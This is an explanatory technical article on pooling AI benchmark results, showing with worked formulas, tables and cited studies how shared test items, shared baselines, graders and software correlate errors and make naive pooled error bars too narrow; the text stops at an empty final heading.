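# Pooling AI evaluation results that share test items or a baseline: correlated errors and overstated precision

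## Pooling results and what shared error does to precision

Meta-analysis combines the results of several studies into one estimate. It is well established in medicine and the social sciences, where a single trial is often too small to settle a question. AI researchers now use it to combine evaluation scores from many papers, laboratories and models into one average with an error range. The usual formulas for that range assume that errors in the results are independent, but in AI evaluations they often are not. Laboratories that test different models frequently use the same list of questions, and one paper may compare ten new systems with a single older model. If the questions happen to be easy, or the older model happens to score low, many results shift in the same direction. Averaging does not remove this shared error, so the usual formulas give an error range that is too narrow.

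### A score is an estimate

A benchmark is a fixed set of items (questions, tasks or prompts), and a model's score is usually the share of items it gets right. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats those items as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of similar items. On this view the quantity of interest is the average score over the whole population. The benchmark score estimates it, and the gap between the two is the estimation error, also known as sampling error. (Someone who cares only about the exact items in the set faces a smaller error, a distinction that NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* makes explicit.)

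Nobody can see the estimation error of a particular score. Its typical size, though, follows from the data. That size is the standard error, and its square is the variance of the estimate. If a model gets a proportion p right out of n independent items,

standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n ).

HumanEval, a set of programming problems, has 164 items. If a model solves half of them, the standard error of its score is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 164), or about 4 percentage points. The customary 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from roughly 42% to 58%. Four times as many items would halve the standard error. Pooling is meant to reduce it in the same way, by adding other people's data.

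That formula assumes independence, which can fail even within a single score. MGSM, a test of school mathematics, has 2,500 items, but they are 250 problems, each given in several languages, and a model that fails a problem in French will probably fail it in German too. When Miller allowed for this with Anthropic's models, the standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 groups of text, it rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. Pooling scores raises the same problem, with the correlation between whole scores instead of between items.

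### Weighted averages, and two views of what they estimate

Most meta-analysis methods are versions of a weighted average, according to *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses* (Deeks, Higgins and colleagues, 2026) in the Cochrane handbook, the standard manual for reviews of medical evidence. The analyst multiplies each result by a weight, adds up the products and divides by the sum of the weights. The weight is usually the inverse of the variance, 1/SE², so that more precise results count for more.

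Suppose one team measures a model's accuracy at 70% with a standard error of 1 point, and another measures it at 75% with a standard error of 2 points. Weighting each result by the inverse of its variance gives weights of 1 and 1/4. The pooled estimate is (70 + 75/4) / 1.25 = 71%, and its standard error is 1/√1.25, or 0.89 points. A plain average would have a standard error of 1.12 points, which is larger than that of the first result alone. When the errors are independent, inverse-variance weights give the smallest standard error of any weighted average.

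The example assumes that both teams measured the same thing. A fixed-effect model likewise assumes that all the results are estimates of one true value and differ only because of estimation error. This is a strong assumption for AI evaluations. A prompting technique might add eight points on arithmetic and one point on law exams, and testing more items would not remove that difference. This variation in the true effect is called heterogeneity.

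A random-effects model assumes that each study has its own true value and that these values scatter around a mean. The analyst estimates both the mean and the variance of the scatter, written τ² (tau squared). *Multivariate meta-analysis* (Jackson, Riley and White, 2011) distinguishes this scatter, called heterogeneity, from estimation error. Estimation error is the variation that would appear if researchers repeated the same study many times, while heterogeneity is the variation in what different studies would find without any such error. The analyst adds τ² to the variance of each result, so the weights become 1/(SE² + τ²). This makes the weights more equal and widens the interval around the mean. If τ² is zero, the model gives the same answer as one that assumes a single true value.

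A random-effects interval describes uncertainty about the mean of the true values. Deeks and colleagues point out that with many studies, this interval can be very narrow even when the true values differ widely. To describe that spread, they recommend a prediction interval, which gives a range for the true value in a new, similar study.

The random-effects model does not account for shared errors either, although it usually gives wider intervals than the fixed-effect model. In their ordinary form, both models treat the estimation errors of different results as independent. The random-effects model adds τ², which represents real differences between studies, not chance errors they have in common.

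### From correlated errors to the design effect

The covariance of two results' estimation errors measures how much luck the results share. It is the average product of the two errors over many hypothetical repetitions, each with a fresh draw of items. The covariance is positive if the two results tend to be too high together and too low together, and zero if their errors are independent. Dividing it by the product of the two standard errors gives the correlation, ρ (rho), which ranges from −1 to 1.

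This correlation is between errors and has little to do with how close the scores are. A weak model at 40% and a strong one at 85% can have highly correlated errors, because an easy sample of items raises both scores. In medicine, Jackson and colleagues attribute such correlation to measuring two outcomes on the same patients in a trial. In AI evaluation, the shared benchmark items correspond to the patients. Pustejovsky and Tipton (2021), in *Meta-analysis with Robust Variance Estimation*, distinguish correlated errors from similarity in the true effects found by one research group, which may arise from common methods, for example. That similarity is a form of heterogeneity and can occur alongside correlated errors.

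Now take k results, each with variance σ², and let every pair of errors have correlation ρ. Their variances and covariances fill a table with k rows and k columns, the covariance matrix. The k cells on the diagonal each hold a variance, σ². The other k(k − 1) cells each hold a covariance, ρσ². The variance of a sum is the total of all the cells, and turning the sum into an average divides that total by k². This leaves

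variance of the average = (σ²/k) × (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

The first factor is the familiar variance for independent results. The second is the design effect, a name that comes from the survey statistician Leslie Kish, and it is the factor by which shared error multiplies the variance. Dividing k by it gives the effective number of results,

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ),

meaning the number of independent results that would be equally precise.

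If ten results each have a standard error of 2 points and their errors are independent, their average has a standard error of 2/√10 = 0.63 points. If ρ = 0.5 instead, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5 and the standard error is 0.63 × √5.5 = 1.48 points, so the average is only as precise as one from about 1.8 independent results. An analyst who overlooked the correlation would publish an interval less than half as wide as it should be.

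Adding more results hardly improves precision. Each error behaves as if it had a common part, with variance ρσ², and a private part, with variance (1 − ρ)σ². Averaging shrinks the private parts towards zero. The common part is the same in every result, so averaging leaves it unchanged, as it would a bias. With σ = 2 points and ρ = 0.5, the standard error never falls below 2 × √0.5 = 1.41 points, and the effective number of results never exceeds 1/ρ = 2.

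| Number of results | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 | 1.48 | 1.73 | 1.95 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.87 | 1.48 | 1.91 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.66 | 1.42 | 1.90 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.63 | 1.41 | 1.90 |

*Standard error of the average, in points, when each result has a standard error of 2 points.*

In the column for ρ = 0.1, a correlation many people would dismiss as negligible, even an unlimited number of results gives only as much precision as ten independent ones. The loss of precision depends on the product of the correlation and the number of results, so a tiny correlation can matter in a big group. *Including variants on randomized trials* (Higgins, Eldridge and Li, 2024) gives an example from a trial that assigned whole classrooms to a treatment. The correlation between children in the same classroom is only 0.02, but with about 30 children per classroom, the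 design effect is 1.58, and the 295 children in the treatment group count as 187.

Errors were highly correlated in a recent AI experiment. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) examined how much averaging a team's answers improves accuracy, using 2.51 million answers from 15 open-weight models to questions that call for a rough numerical estimate. Across questions, the errors of two answers from the same model correlated at 0.906, so thirty answers were worth about 1.1 independent ones. Errors of answers from different models correlated at 0.591, so thirty of those were worth about 1.65. In practice, teams of thirty copies of one model reduced the error of a single answer by a median of 1.7%. These correlations are for individual answers and don't carry over to whole benchmark scores, but the same formula applies to both.

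Higgins and colleagues also mention that studies whose analysts ignored the clustering get too much weight. The same happens to a group of correlated results in a pool. Suppose we add an eleventh result to the ten above, also with a standard error of 2 points, from a different benchmark with independent errors. The naive formula gives the ten together 91% of the weight. Their average actually has a variance of 2.2, against 4 for the eleventh result, so inverse-variance weighting should give them about 65%. Ignoring the shared error here shifts the pooled estimate as well as its error range.

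Shared error can also hide heterogeneity, because it moves all the results together and adds nothing to the scatter between them. With ρ = 0.5 and a standard error of 2, estimation error alone scatters the results around their average by about 1.41 points, but an analyst who assumes independence expects 2. Real differences between studies with a standard deviation of 1.41 points would raise the scatter to 2, and the analyst would estimate τ² at about zero and conclude that the studies agree. Close agreement among results on the same items is also weak evidence that any of them is right, since they may all share the same error.

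### Why the same correlation helps a comparison

None of this makes shared items a bad thing. For two results A and B, the variance of the difference is

variance of (A − B) = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance,

and the covariance now carries a minus sign. An easy draw of items lifts both scores, and the lift cancels in the subtraction. Take two models, each with a standard error of 2 points, and ρ = 0.5. Their average has a standard error of 1.73, where the independence formula gives 1.41. Their difference has a standard error of 2.00, where the independence formula gives 2.83. One mistaken assumption about one pair of scores makes the average look too precise and the comparison too imprecise. Simply widening every error bar to be safe would therefore be wrong for comparisons.

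Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, uses school exams to explain the gain from comparing models on the same items. If one student scores 50% on this year's exam and another scores 60% on last year's, last year's exam may have been easier. The same gap on a single exam is stronger evidence that the students differ in ability. For models near 50% on HumanEval, Wang puts the standard error of the difference between two models at 6 points when the analysis ignores the shared items, and at 4 points when it is paired, taking the difference item by item. Also averaging several answers per question reduces it to 1 or 2 points. Together, pairing and averaging lower the smallest statistically significant gap from 11 points to between 2 and 4.

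Wang also gives a rule of thumb, based on a very large number of model pairs, that the variance of the paired difference on many benchmarks is about the same as the variance of one model's score. If the two scores are equally noisy, these variances are equal exactly when ρ = 0.5, so the correlation in the worked example is fairly ordinary for two models tested on the same items.

### Shared items and shared baselines

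Test items are the most visible thing AI results share. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examines two public leaderboards, Hugging Face's with 349 models and Stanford's with 71. Both use questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Models tend to get the same questions wrong, and more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors. An average of scores across these leaderboards combines hundreds of results, but they rest largely on one sample of questions. The correlation between two scores depends on how many items they share and how similarly the models perform on those items.

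Results can also share a baseline, the reference system against which researchers measure an improvement. Each result is then a contrast, the new system's score minus the baseline's score. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) gathers such contrasts from nine published studies of multi-agent systems, in which several language-model agents exchange messages before they answer. The baseline is a single model working without such exchanges, and the studies often compare several multi-agent systems with the same single-model score.

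Suppose a shared baseline scores two points too low by chance. Every contrast against it is then two points too high, and so is their average, however many systems the study tested. This can happen even if the systems' own errors are independent; if all the scores are also equally noisy, the correlation between two such contrasts is one half. Studies often have both shared items and a shared baseline, and the two effects partly offset each other. Testing a system and its baseline on the same items makes each contrast more precise, because the error from the choice of items largely cancels. But any error that remains in the baseline's score shifts every contrast in the same direction, and pooling the contrasts does not remove it.

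## Deciding what the pooled number describes and listing what the results share

Whether two results share an error depends on what the analyst wants to estimate. Suppose five laboratories run one model on the same questions, which happen to be easier than most questions of their kind. All five scores are too high as estimates of how well the model does on such questions in general, but not as estimates of how well it does on these particular questions. The two targets need different standard errors, so the analyst has to choose one before calculating anything. The analyst then lists what each pair of results has in common.

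### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

NIST, the US standards institute, calls these targets benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the fixed set of items in a benchmark, and generalized accuracy is its performance on all potential items similar to those.

A little algebra shows where the shared error comes from. A model may answer the same question differently from one attempt to the next, so each item i has some probability pᵢ that the model gets it right. Let b be the average of these probabilities over the items in the benchmark, and μ the average over all similar items. Then b is the benchmark accuracy, μ is the generalized accuracy, and the score in laboratory j is

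score = μ + (b − μ) + eⱼ,

where eⱼ is the luck of the particular answers that the model gave in that laboratory. If the target is b, the error is eⱼ alone, and because each laboratory gets fresh answers, the errors are independent. If the target is μ, the error is (b − μ) + eⱼ, and the part b − μ is the same in every laboratory. The choice of items is a source of error, and a shared one, only for generalized accuracy.

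NIST's researchers tested 22 language models on GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in several languages). A summary of the work, NIST's *New Report*, compares the widths of 95% confidence intervals on GPQA-Diamond. The simplest method divides the standard deviation of the item results by √n, which treats differences in difficulty between items as chance. For benchmark accuracy, its intervals were much wider than those from a method that counts only the variation in answers. For generalized accuracy, the simple intervals are valid, but they were the widest of three kinds. Running several trials per item gave narrower intervals, and a generalized linear mixed model gave the narrowest. This model is a regression that estimates an ability for each language model and a difficulty for each item, and it needs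 more assumptions about the data. Because the uncertainty in generalized accuracy includes differences in difficulty between items, two language models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

The same choice has a large effect on a pool. GPQA-Diamond has only 198 questions, as the research organisation Epoch AI notes in *Why benchmarking is hard*. Suppose five laboratories each run one model through all of them once, and it scores about 50% every time. A single score has a standard error of √(0.25/198), or 3.55 points. The usual formula for independent results gives 3.55/√5 = 1.6 points for the average, as though the laboratories had used 990 different questions. Now suppose that 70% of the variance comes from differences between items and 30% from variation in the answers. Averaging over five laboratories divides only the 30% by five, so for generalized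 accuracy

standard error = 3.55 × √(0.7 + 0.3/5) = 3.1 points.

The 95% interval runs from about 44% to 56%, compared with 47% to 53% for the naive interval. Adding more laboratories could not reduce the standard error below 3.0 points. For benchmark accuracy, the item part of the variance drops out and the standard error is 3.55 × √(0.3/5) = 0.9 points. The naive standard error of 1.6 points is nearly double the correct value for benchmark accuracy and about half the correct value for the other target.

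Most people who pool results want to measure an ability, so they are interested in generalized accuracy. Some, however, care only about a fixed set of items. Wang mentions driving tests with a published list of questions, where the goal is to know the answers to those questions. Another example is an analyst who only wants to check whether other laboratories can reproduce a published benchmark score.

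### How much of the noise comes from the items

The 70% in the example is something that researchers can measure. Wang separates data noise, which comes from the choice of questions, from prediction noise, which comes from the answers the model happens to give. Their variances add up to the total. For items that are either right or wrong, the variance per item is

b(1 − b) = average of (pᵢ − b)² + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ),

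with data noise first on the right-hand side and prediction noise after it. Dividing by the number of items gives the squared standard error of a score.

Two models that both score 50% can have entirely different sources of variance. If a model always solves the same half of the items and always fails the other half, all of its variance is data noise, and a second laboratory that repeats the test learns nothing new. For a model with a 50% chance on every item, all of the variance is prediction noise, and five laboratories using the same items estimate its accuracy as precisely as five using different items. In general, when the target is generalized accuracy, the correlation ρ between two laboratories' scores for the same model equals data noise's share of the total variance, and this ρ is used directly in the design effect.

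You can't tell this share from the average score. NIST compared two BIG-Bench Hard tasks on which a set of models averaged roughly 83%. One consists of word problems about simple tables, and the other involves judging whether a logical argument is valid. The models were more consistent on each table question than on each logic question, and their performance varied more between table questions. Repeated runs of the table task would therefore have more strongly correlated errors, even though the scores and the usual standard errors look the same for both tasks.

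On Wang's website there are measurements for 150 model versions on two benchmarks of real software bugs. On SWE-bench Verified, with 500 tasks, the total standard error of one model's score is 2.2 points and the data part is 1.8. On SWE-bench Pro, with 731 tasks, the figures are 1.6 and 1.3. Squaring and dividing shows that items account for about two thirds of the variance on both. (The share is much smaller for paired differences between models.)

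Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, measured the same ratio under its older name, the intraclass correlation. They mostly ran 64 trials per question. The ratio ranged across models from 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES, which requires a model to find and combine facts from several documents, and from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, a test for AI agents that use tools. In the five-laboratory example, the GAIA range would put the standard error between 2.4 and 3.2 points, at least 1.5 times the naive 1.6.

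The low value came from GPT-4o on GAIA's hardest level, where it got 6.6% of answers right and was very inconsistent. GPT-5 scored 44.2% there, with a ratio of 0.63. That level has only 26 questions, so repeated trials can make a score look more precise than it is. One formula in the paper, √(p(1 − p)/(nT)) for n items and T trials, treats every answer as independent and gives GPT-5 a standard error of 1.2 points. A later formula divides the variance between items by n and only the variance within items by nT, which gives about 7.8 points. The later formula is the right one for generalized accuracy. For a fixed number of answers, using more items also lowers the standard error more than running more trials per item. Mustahsan and colleagues calculate that if the variance between items is five times the variance within them, 100 items with 4 trials each give a standard error 68% lower than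 10 items with 40 trials each.

The share can change with a run's settings, such as temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, Wang found that prediction noise dominated the differences between models at a temperature of 0.8 and data noise dominated at 0.2, while the total noise was about the same. A table of scores and standard errors would look much the same in both cases, so an analyst has to either estimate the share from repeated runs with results for each item or guess it.

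### What two results can share

As with items, variation in anything else that goes into a score counts as error only if the target averages over it. A grader's quirks, for example, are part of the quantity if the pooled number describes accuracy as that grader judges it, but if the number describes accuracy in general, they are errors shared by every result that used the grader. Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Reliability* lists prompt format, random sampling of answers, disagreement between annotators, item selection and ambiguous scoring rules among the sources of inconsistency. Two results may share any of these except the random sampling, which is done afresh in each run.

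| What the results share | Where to look | What happens to the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Test items | Benchmark name, version and subset | An easy sample raises all the scores |
| Translated or reworked items | Origin of each benchmark's questions | Same as above, but weaker where rewording changed the difficulty |
| Baseline run | One baseline score behind several contrasts | A baseline that scores low by luck raises every contrast |
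| Grader | Grading model and its prompt, or the annotators | The same marking mistakes recur across results |
| Test software | Evaluation package, agent software, prompt template, time limits | A setting that helps or hinders models affects every run |
| Model family | Base model behind each system | True scores are similar, and item errors match more closely |

The easiest method is a spreadsheet with one row per result and one column per ingredient. Twenty results make 190 pairs, and a few lines of code can find every pair with a matching entry. Filling in the columns takes longer, partly because names are unreliable.

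Benchmarks with different names may contain the same questions. EU20-MMLU and m_mmlu, two multilingual test sets used in *Gold vs. Translation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026), are both machine translations of MMLU. If a pool includes MMLU and its Swedish and Norwegian versions, those three benchmarks supply only one sample of questions. Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, collected 5,371 developer-reported scores on 148 benchmarks. They grouped benchmarks with common question sources into families so that they could hold out a whole family at once when testing predictions.

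One benchmark name can also cover different tests. Lin and Lin ran a check that excluded 38 benchmarks whose reported scores came from conflicting protocols. Such conflicts matter most for agents. According to Epoch AI, the prompt usually has little effect on modern reasoning models in simple tests like GPQA-Diamond. It reports that the scaffold, the software that operates an agent, has a very large effect on tests like SWE-bench Verified. Two agent results with the same scaffold share its effect. If their scaffolds differ, some of the gap between the results is real variation in what was measured.

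When many models come from the same families, the precision of a pooled number depends on whether it describes the listed models or models in general. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 4,000 entries on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, many of which are retrained, merged or compressed versions of a few base models. It calls this pseudo-replication and warns that it inflates precision. The warning doesn't apply to an average over exactly those entries, because that average involves no sampling of models. But anyone who uses the entries to estimate how a technique affects models in general has far fewer than 4,000 independent cases.

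### Nested and crossed sharing

Sharing is nested when each smaller group falls entirely within one larger group. For example, a paper may report several runs, a laboratory may publish several papers, and each laboratory may use its own test items and software. If so, results from different laboratories share nothing, and the analyst can treat each laboratory as one independent group.

Sharing is crossed when a result shares one thing with some results and another thing with others. Suppose three laboratories, each with its own software, test their own models on the same three benchmarks. Each of the nine results shares its software with two others and its items with another two. If shared items produce a correlation of 0.5 and shared software one of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 2 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.1 = 2.2. If each result has a standard error of 2 points, the average of all nine has a standard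 error of 0.99. An analyst who groups the results by laboratory and assumes that the groups are independent gets a design effect of 1.2 and a standard error of 0.73. Grouping by benchmark gives 0.94, which is much closer only because shared items produce the larger correlation in this example.

These nine results cannot be split into two groups that share nothing, which is a problem for methods that require independent clusters. Public leaderboards have this crossed structure on a large scale. Hardy and colleagues divided the variation in leaderboard scores among four overlapping labels. The benchmark alone accounted for 43%, the contributor who submitted the model for 9%, the architecture for 4% and the type of deployment or tuning for 2%. Combinations of labels and unexplained variation made up the rest. These shares include real differences in ability, so they are not error correlations,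 but they suggest that an analyst who records a model's architecture and ignores who made it will miss some of the dependence.

### Correlated ability and correlated error

Epoch AI has also measured how similarly pairs of benchmarks rank models. The median rank correlation was 0.73 overall, 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. The ρ in the design effect is a different kind of correlation, so 0.73 is not an estimate of it.

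Epoch's figure is a correlation across models, so models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on another. ρ is a correlation across new draws of items, with the models held fixed. If two teams write their questions independently, an unusually easy set in one benchmark doesn't affect how hard the other is, so the errors are independent even if both benchmarks rank every model in the same order. If a model's score has a standard error of 3 points on each benchmark, the average of the two scores has a standard error of 2.1.

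Thellmann and colleagues' study has both kinds. They tested 29 models on translated MMLU questions and on benchmarks written by people in the local language. Agreement between the rankings, where 1 is a perfect match, ranged from 0.89 for local exams with a similar curriculum to 0.51 for facts about Sweden. The exams and MMLU come from separate sources, so the high agreement reflects the models' ability. MMLU and its translation also share the same questions, so a chance effect of which questions were chosen shows up in both scores.

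Correlations across models also depend heavily on which models are in the sample. Epoch points out that one of its benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any test would rank models that far apart in the same order. Another covers only models released since December 2024, which tests could more easily rank differently. These correlations don't indicate how large the estimation error of a score is.

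Correlated abilities do affect what an average means. The prompting technique that adds eight points on arithmetic and one on law exams adds an average of 6.8 points over five arithmetic benchmarks and one law benchmark, but 4.5 over the two abilities. Both averages are correct, and which one to use depends on whether the question is about the benchmarks or the abilities. *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* (2026) gives a real example from tests of models that interpret the physical world. In a suite of 12 equally weighted benchmarks, pointing at objects gets two twelfths of the weight and spatial reasoning about video gets one twelfth, only because the suite includes two pointing tests.

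Correlated ability across benchmarks does not change the standard error if the list of benchmarks is fixed. But if the analyst wants an average over benchmarks in general, treating the five arithmetic tests as independent overstates precision, just as it would for five children from one classroom. The similarity between the tests is a form of heterogeneity, not shared estimation error.

Wang's suggestion for combining several benchmarks depends on the same distinction. For each benchmark, the analyst divides the difference between two models by its standard error to get a z-score, and then calculates

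combined z = Σ wᵢzᵢ / √(Σ wᵢ²),

where the weights wᵢ reflect how much each benchmark should count. Wang recommends equal weights as a starting point. Weights of √N, where N is the number of questions, would give each question an equal say, but this makes less sense when the benchmarks measure different abilities. The denominator is correct only if the errors are independent. That is reasonable for MMLU and HumanEval, however similarly they rank models, and wrong for MMLU and a translation of it.

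Even separate items may not be independent. Hardy and colleagues tested the items in the leaderboard's six benchmarks for dependence. They fitted six statistical models of how abilities might be organised, from one general ability to a separate ability for each benchmark, and repeated the analysis on 400 random subsets of items. Once a statistical model has accounted for ability, success on one item should no longer help to predict success on another, but some pairs of items stayed correlated in every version. The best compromise had a general ability plus a specific one for each benchmark, but the more flexible models still fit well when items were randomly shuffled between benchmarks. Much of the remaining dependence must therefore cross benchmark boundaries.

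Hardy and colleagues suggest habits such as failing to follow an answer format as one possible cause of the leftover correlation between benchmarks. A model with this habit loses points on every benchmark that is strict about format. Those lost points are part of the result if the target is how the model performs under the test's rules. If the target is what the model knows, they are an error common to all its scores, and writing the questions independently does not remove it. Hardy and colleagues' test detects leftover correlation without identifying its cause, and with thousands of models it can detect even a very small correlation. Their finding is a good reason to doubt that separate benchmarks are fully independent, but it does not give a value for ρ.

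*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) gives a simpler sign of overlap between benchmarks. Researchers hid some of the results of 16 AI systems and tried to predict them from the rest. For 17 of the 54 benchmarks, tasks from other benchmarks predicted the hidden results better than other tasks in the same benchmark did. The reverse was true for the remaining 37. This is evidence about the abilities the benchmarks measure, because predictions across systems can succeed without any shared estimation error.

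### Weights for redundant benchmarks

Several researchers have proposed giving similar benchmarks less weight, so that nobody can change a ranking by adding near-copies of a test. *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus* (2026) builds on four requirements for such weights: every benchmark gets some weight, the weights respect symmetry, small changes in the benchmarks cause only small changes in the weights, and a new benchmark affects only the weights of its neighbours.

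Lin and Lin base their weights on benchmark descriptions. A language model turns each description into a list of numbers, which gives a distance dᵢⱼ between any two benchmarks. The weight of benchmark i is then proportional to

1 / Σⱼ exp(−dᵢⱼ² / 2h²),

where h sets how close two descriptions must be to count as neighbours. The sum includes the benchmark itself, so one with no neighbours gets a weight of 1, while two identical ones get 1/2 each. Lin and Lin tested this by listing existing benchmarks again with the same scores. With complete copies, models moved by an average of 1.95 places in the ranking under equal weights and 0.63 places under the new ones.

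The method can backfire when models have scores on different benchmarks. If two near-copies have half a unit of weight each, the ability they measure gets a full unit for a model with both scores but only half a unit for a model with one. Lin and Lin's remedy is to calculate the weights separately for each model from the benchmarks it has scores on, which removed the problem in their controlled tests. The weights keep rankings stable when someone adds duplicates, but they did not make the rankings noticeably better at predicting held-out results.

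Weights based on benchmark descriptions also don't correct the standard error, because benchmarks with similar descriptions don't necessarily share items. Suppose three benchmarks each have a standard error of 2 points. Two are about coding and get a quarter of the weight each, and the third gets half. If the coding benchmarks have separate items and all the errors are independent, the weighted average has a standard error of 2 × √(1/16 + 1/16 + 1/4) = 1.22 points. If the coding benchmarks are the same benchmark under two names, with the same scores, the standard error is 2 × √(1/4 + 1/4) = 1.41 points. The weights can be identical in both cases, so the analyst still has to find out where the questions came from.

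## Errors shared through test items

The analyst can calculate the error two results share from the number of questions they have in common and the item-level correlation, which measures how closely the two models' results agree from one question to the next. This calculation applies only to generalized accuracy, because the choice of items causes no error in benchmark accuracy.

### The covariance of two overlapping scores

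Suppose model A answers n_A items, model B answers n_B items, and n_AB items are in both sets. Let aᵢ be A's result on item i, 1 if right and 0 if wrong, and bⱼ be B's result on item j. Each model's score is the mean of its item results, so the covariance of the two scores is the sum of the covariances of all pairs (aᵢ, bⱼ), divided by n_A × n_B.

If the items are independent draws, A's result on one item has zero covariance with B's result on a different item. Only the n_AB pairs in which both models answer the same item remain. If each of these has covariance c, then

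covariance of the scores = n_AB × c / (n_A × n_B).

The standard errors of the scores are σ_A/√n_A and σ_B/√n_B, where σ_A and σ_B are the standard deviations of the item results. Dividing the covariance by both standard errors, and writing ρ_item for c/(σ_A σ_B), gives

correlation of the scores = ρ_item × n_AB / √(n_A × n_B).

Suppose one model is tested on 1,000 items and another on 500, with 400 items in common and a correlation of 0.5 between the models' results on the same item. Their scores then have a correlation of 0.5 × 400/√500,000 = 0.28. If both models get half their items right, the standard errors of their scores are 1.58 and 2.24 percentage points. The standard error of the plain average is 1.54 points, compared with 1.37 under the independence formula. For the difference between the scores, it is 2.35 points, compared with 2.74 under that formula.

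With full overlap, n_AB, n_A and n_B are equal, so the correlation between the scores is ρ_item, or 0.5 here, whether the benchmark has 500 items or 50,000. A longer benchmark makes each score more precise, but the scores still share the same proportion of the remaining error. If B's 500 items all belong to A's set of 1,000, the correlation is 0.35, because half of A's items are not in B's set.

Geneticists use the same formula with people in place of items. Luo, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-trait analysis of rare-variant association summary statistics using MTAR*, combined studies of blood fats that shared some participants. For two traits and a gene variant that affects neither, they multiply the correlation between the traits by n_C/√(n_A n_B), where n_C is the number of people in both studies. Economists often pool estimates of one relationship from overlapping data. For this,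 Bom and Rachinger (2024), in *Accounting for sample overlap in economics meta-analyses*, give the same formula with ρ_item = 1, a value that would be too high for two different language models.

### Estimating the covariance from a table of answers

To estimate c, the analyst needs both models' results on each shared item. For right-or-wrong items,

c = (share of items both models get right) − p_A × p_B,

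where p_A and p_B are the two accuracies on the shared items. If success on an item were unrelated between the models, they would both be right on a share p_A × p_B of the items, and c would be zero.

Here are three models on the same ten items.

| Model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 80% |
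| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60% |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40% |

A and B are both right on six items, so their item-level covariance is 0.6 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.12. For A and C it is 0.4 − 0.32 = 0.08, and for B and C it is 0.3 − 0.24 = 0.06. The item variances, p(1 − p), are 0.16 for A and 0.24 for both B and C. Dividing these values by the ten items and multiplying by 10,000 to convert proportions to percentage points gives the covariance matrix of the scores.

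| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 160 | 120 | 80 |
| B | 120 | 240 | 60 |
| C | 80 | 60 | 240 |

*Variances and covariances of the three scores, in squared percentage points.*

The nine cells add up to 1,160. Dividing by 3² and taking the square root gives a standard error of 11.4 points for the average of the three scores. The diagonal alone would give 8.4. A quick way to check such a matrix is to average the three models' results on each item and calculate the standard error of those ten averages, which also comes to 11.4 points. (Statistical software usually divides by n − 1 instead of n, which makes a visible difference only in tiny examples like this one.)

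Suppose model C's laboratory used 20 items, including these ten, and C again scored 40%. The variance of C's score falls to 120 squared points. Its covariance with A's score becomes 10 × 0.08/(10 × 20), or 40 squared points, and its covariance with B's becomes 30. The analyst needs item-level answers only for the ten shared items.

A few hundred shared items are enough for a usable estimate of the item-level correlation, but ten are far too few. If two models score near 50% and their item-level correlation is 0.5, an estimate from 400 shared items has a standard error of about 0.04. In the example with 1,000 and 500 items, an error of that size changes the correlation of the scores by about 0.02.

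Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, examined 40 pairs of models on the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard. Accounting for the shared items reduced the number of items needed to tell two models apart by a median factor of 2.15 (range 1.33 to 5.39). For equally accurate models this factor is 1/(1 − ρ_item), and the measured factors fit that formula closely. They correspond to a median item-level correlation of about 0.53 (range 0.25 to 0.81). A default of 0.5 is therefore reasonable when a pair's correlation is unknown, but it could be far from the true value for any particular pair.

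The item-level correlation also depends on how many answers each model gave per question. If the models answer independently, chance variation in the answers adds to each model's variance but not to the covariance, which comes entirely from questions that are easy or hard for both. Suppose the covariance c is 0.125 and, with one answer per question, each item variance is 0.25, a third of it from variation in the answers. The correlation is then 0.5. If each laboratory averages many answers per question, the item variance falls to 0.167 and the correlation rises to 0.75. An analyst who applies a correlation from single-answer runs to averaged ones will therefore underestimate the shared error. Using the covariance from the single-answer runs avoids this problem.

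Survey statisticians met a similar problem when they measured changes in employment. In the Swedish Labour Force Survey, seven eighths of the people interviewed in one quarter are interviewed again in the next. Andersson, Andersson and Lundquist, in *Estimation of change in a rotation panel design*, describe the traditional method, which multiplies the correlation between people's answers in the two quarters by 7/8. But the published totals are also adjusted for age and job-seeker registration, which makes their errors less correlated than the raw answers. In simulations, the traditional method underestimated the variance of the change in employment by 21%. Using the correlation of the residuals left after the adjustment reduced the underestimate to 3%. Likewise, if a benchmark score is adjusted for item difficulty, the correlation should come from the adjusted results.

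### Standard errors for pairs of models and groups of questions

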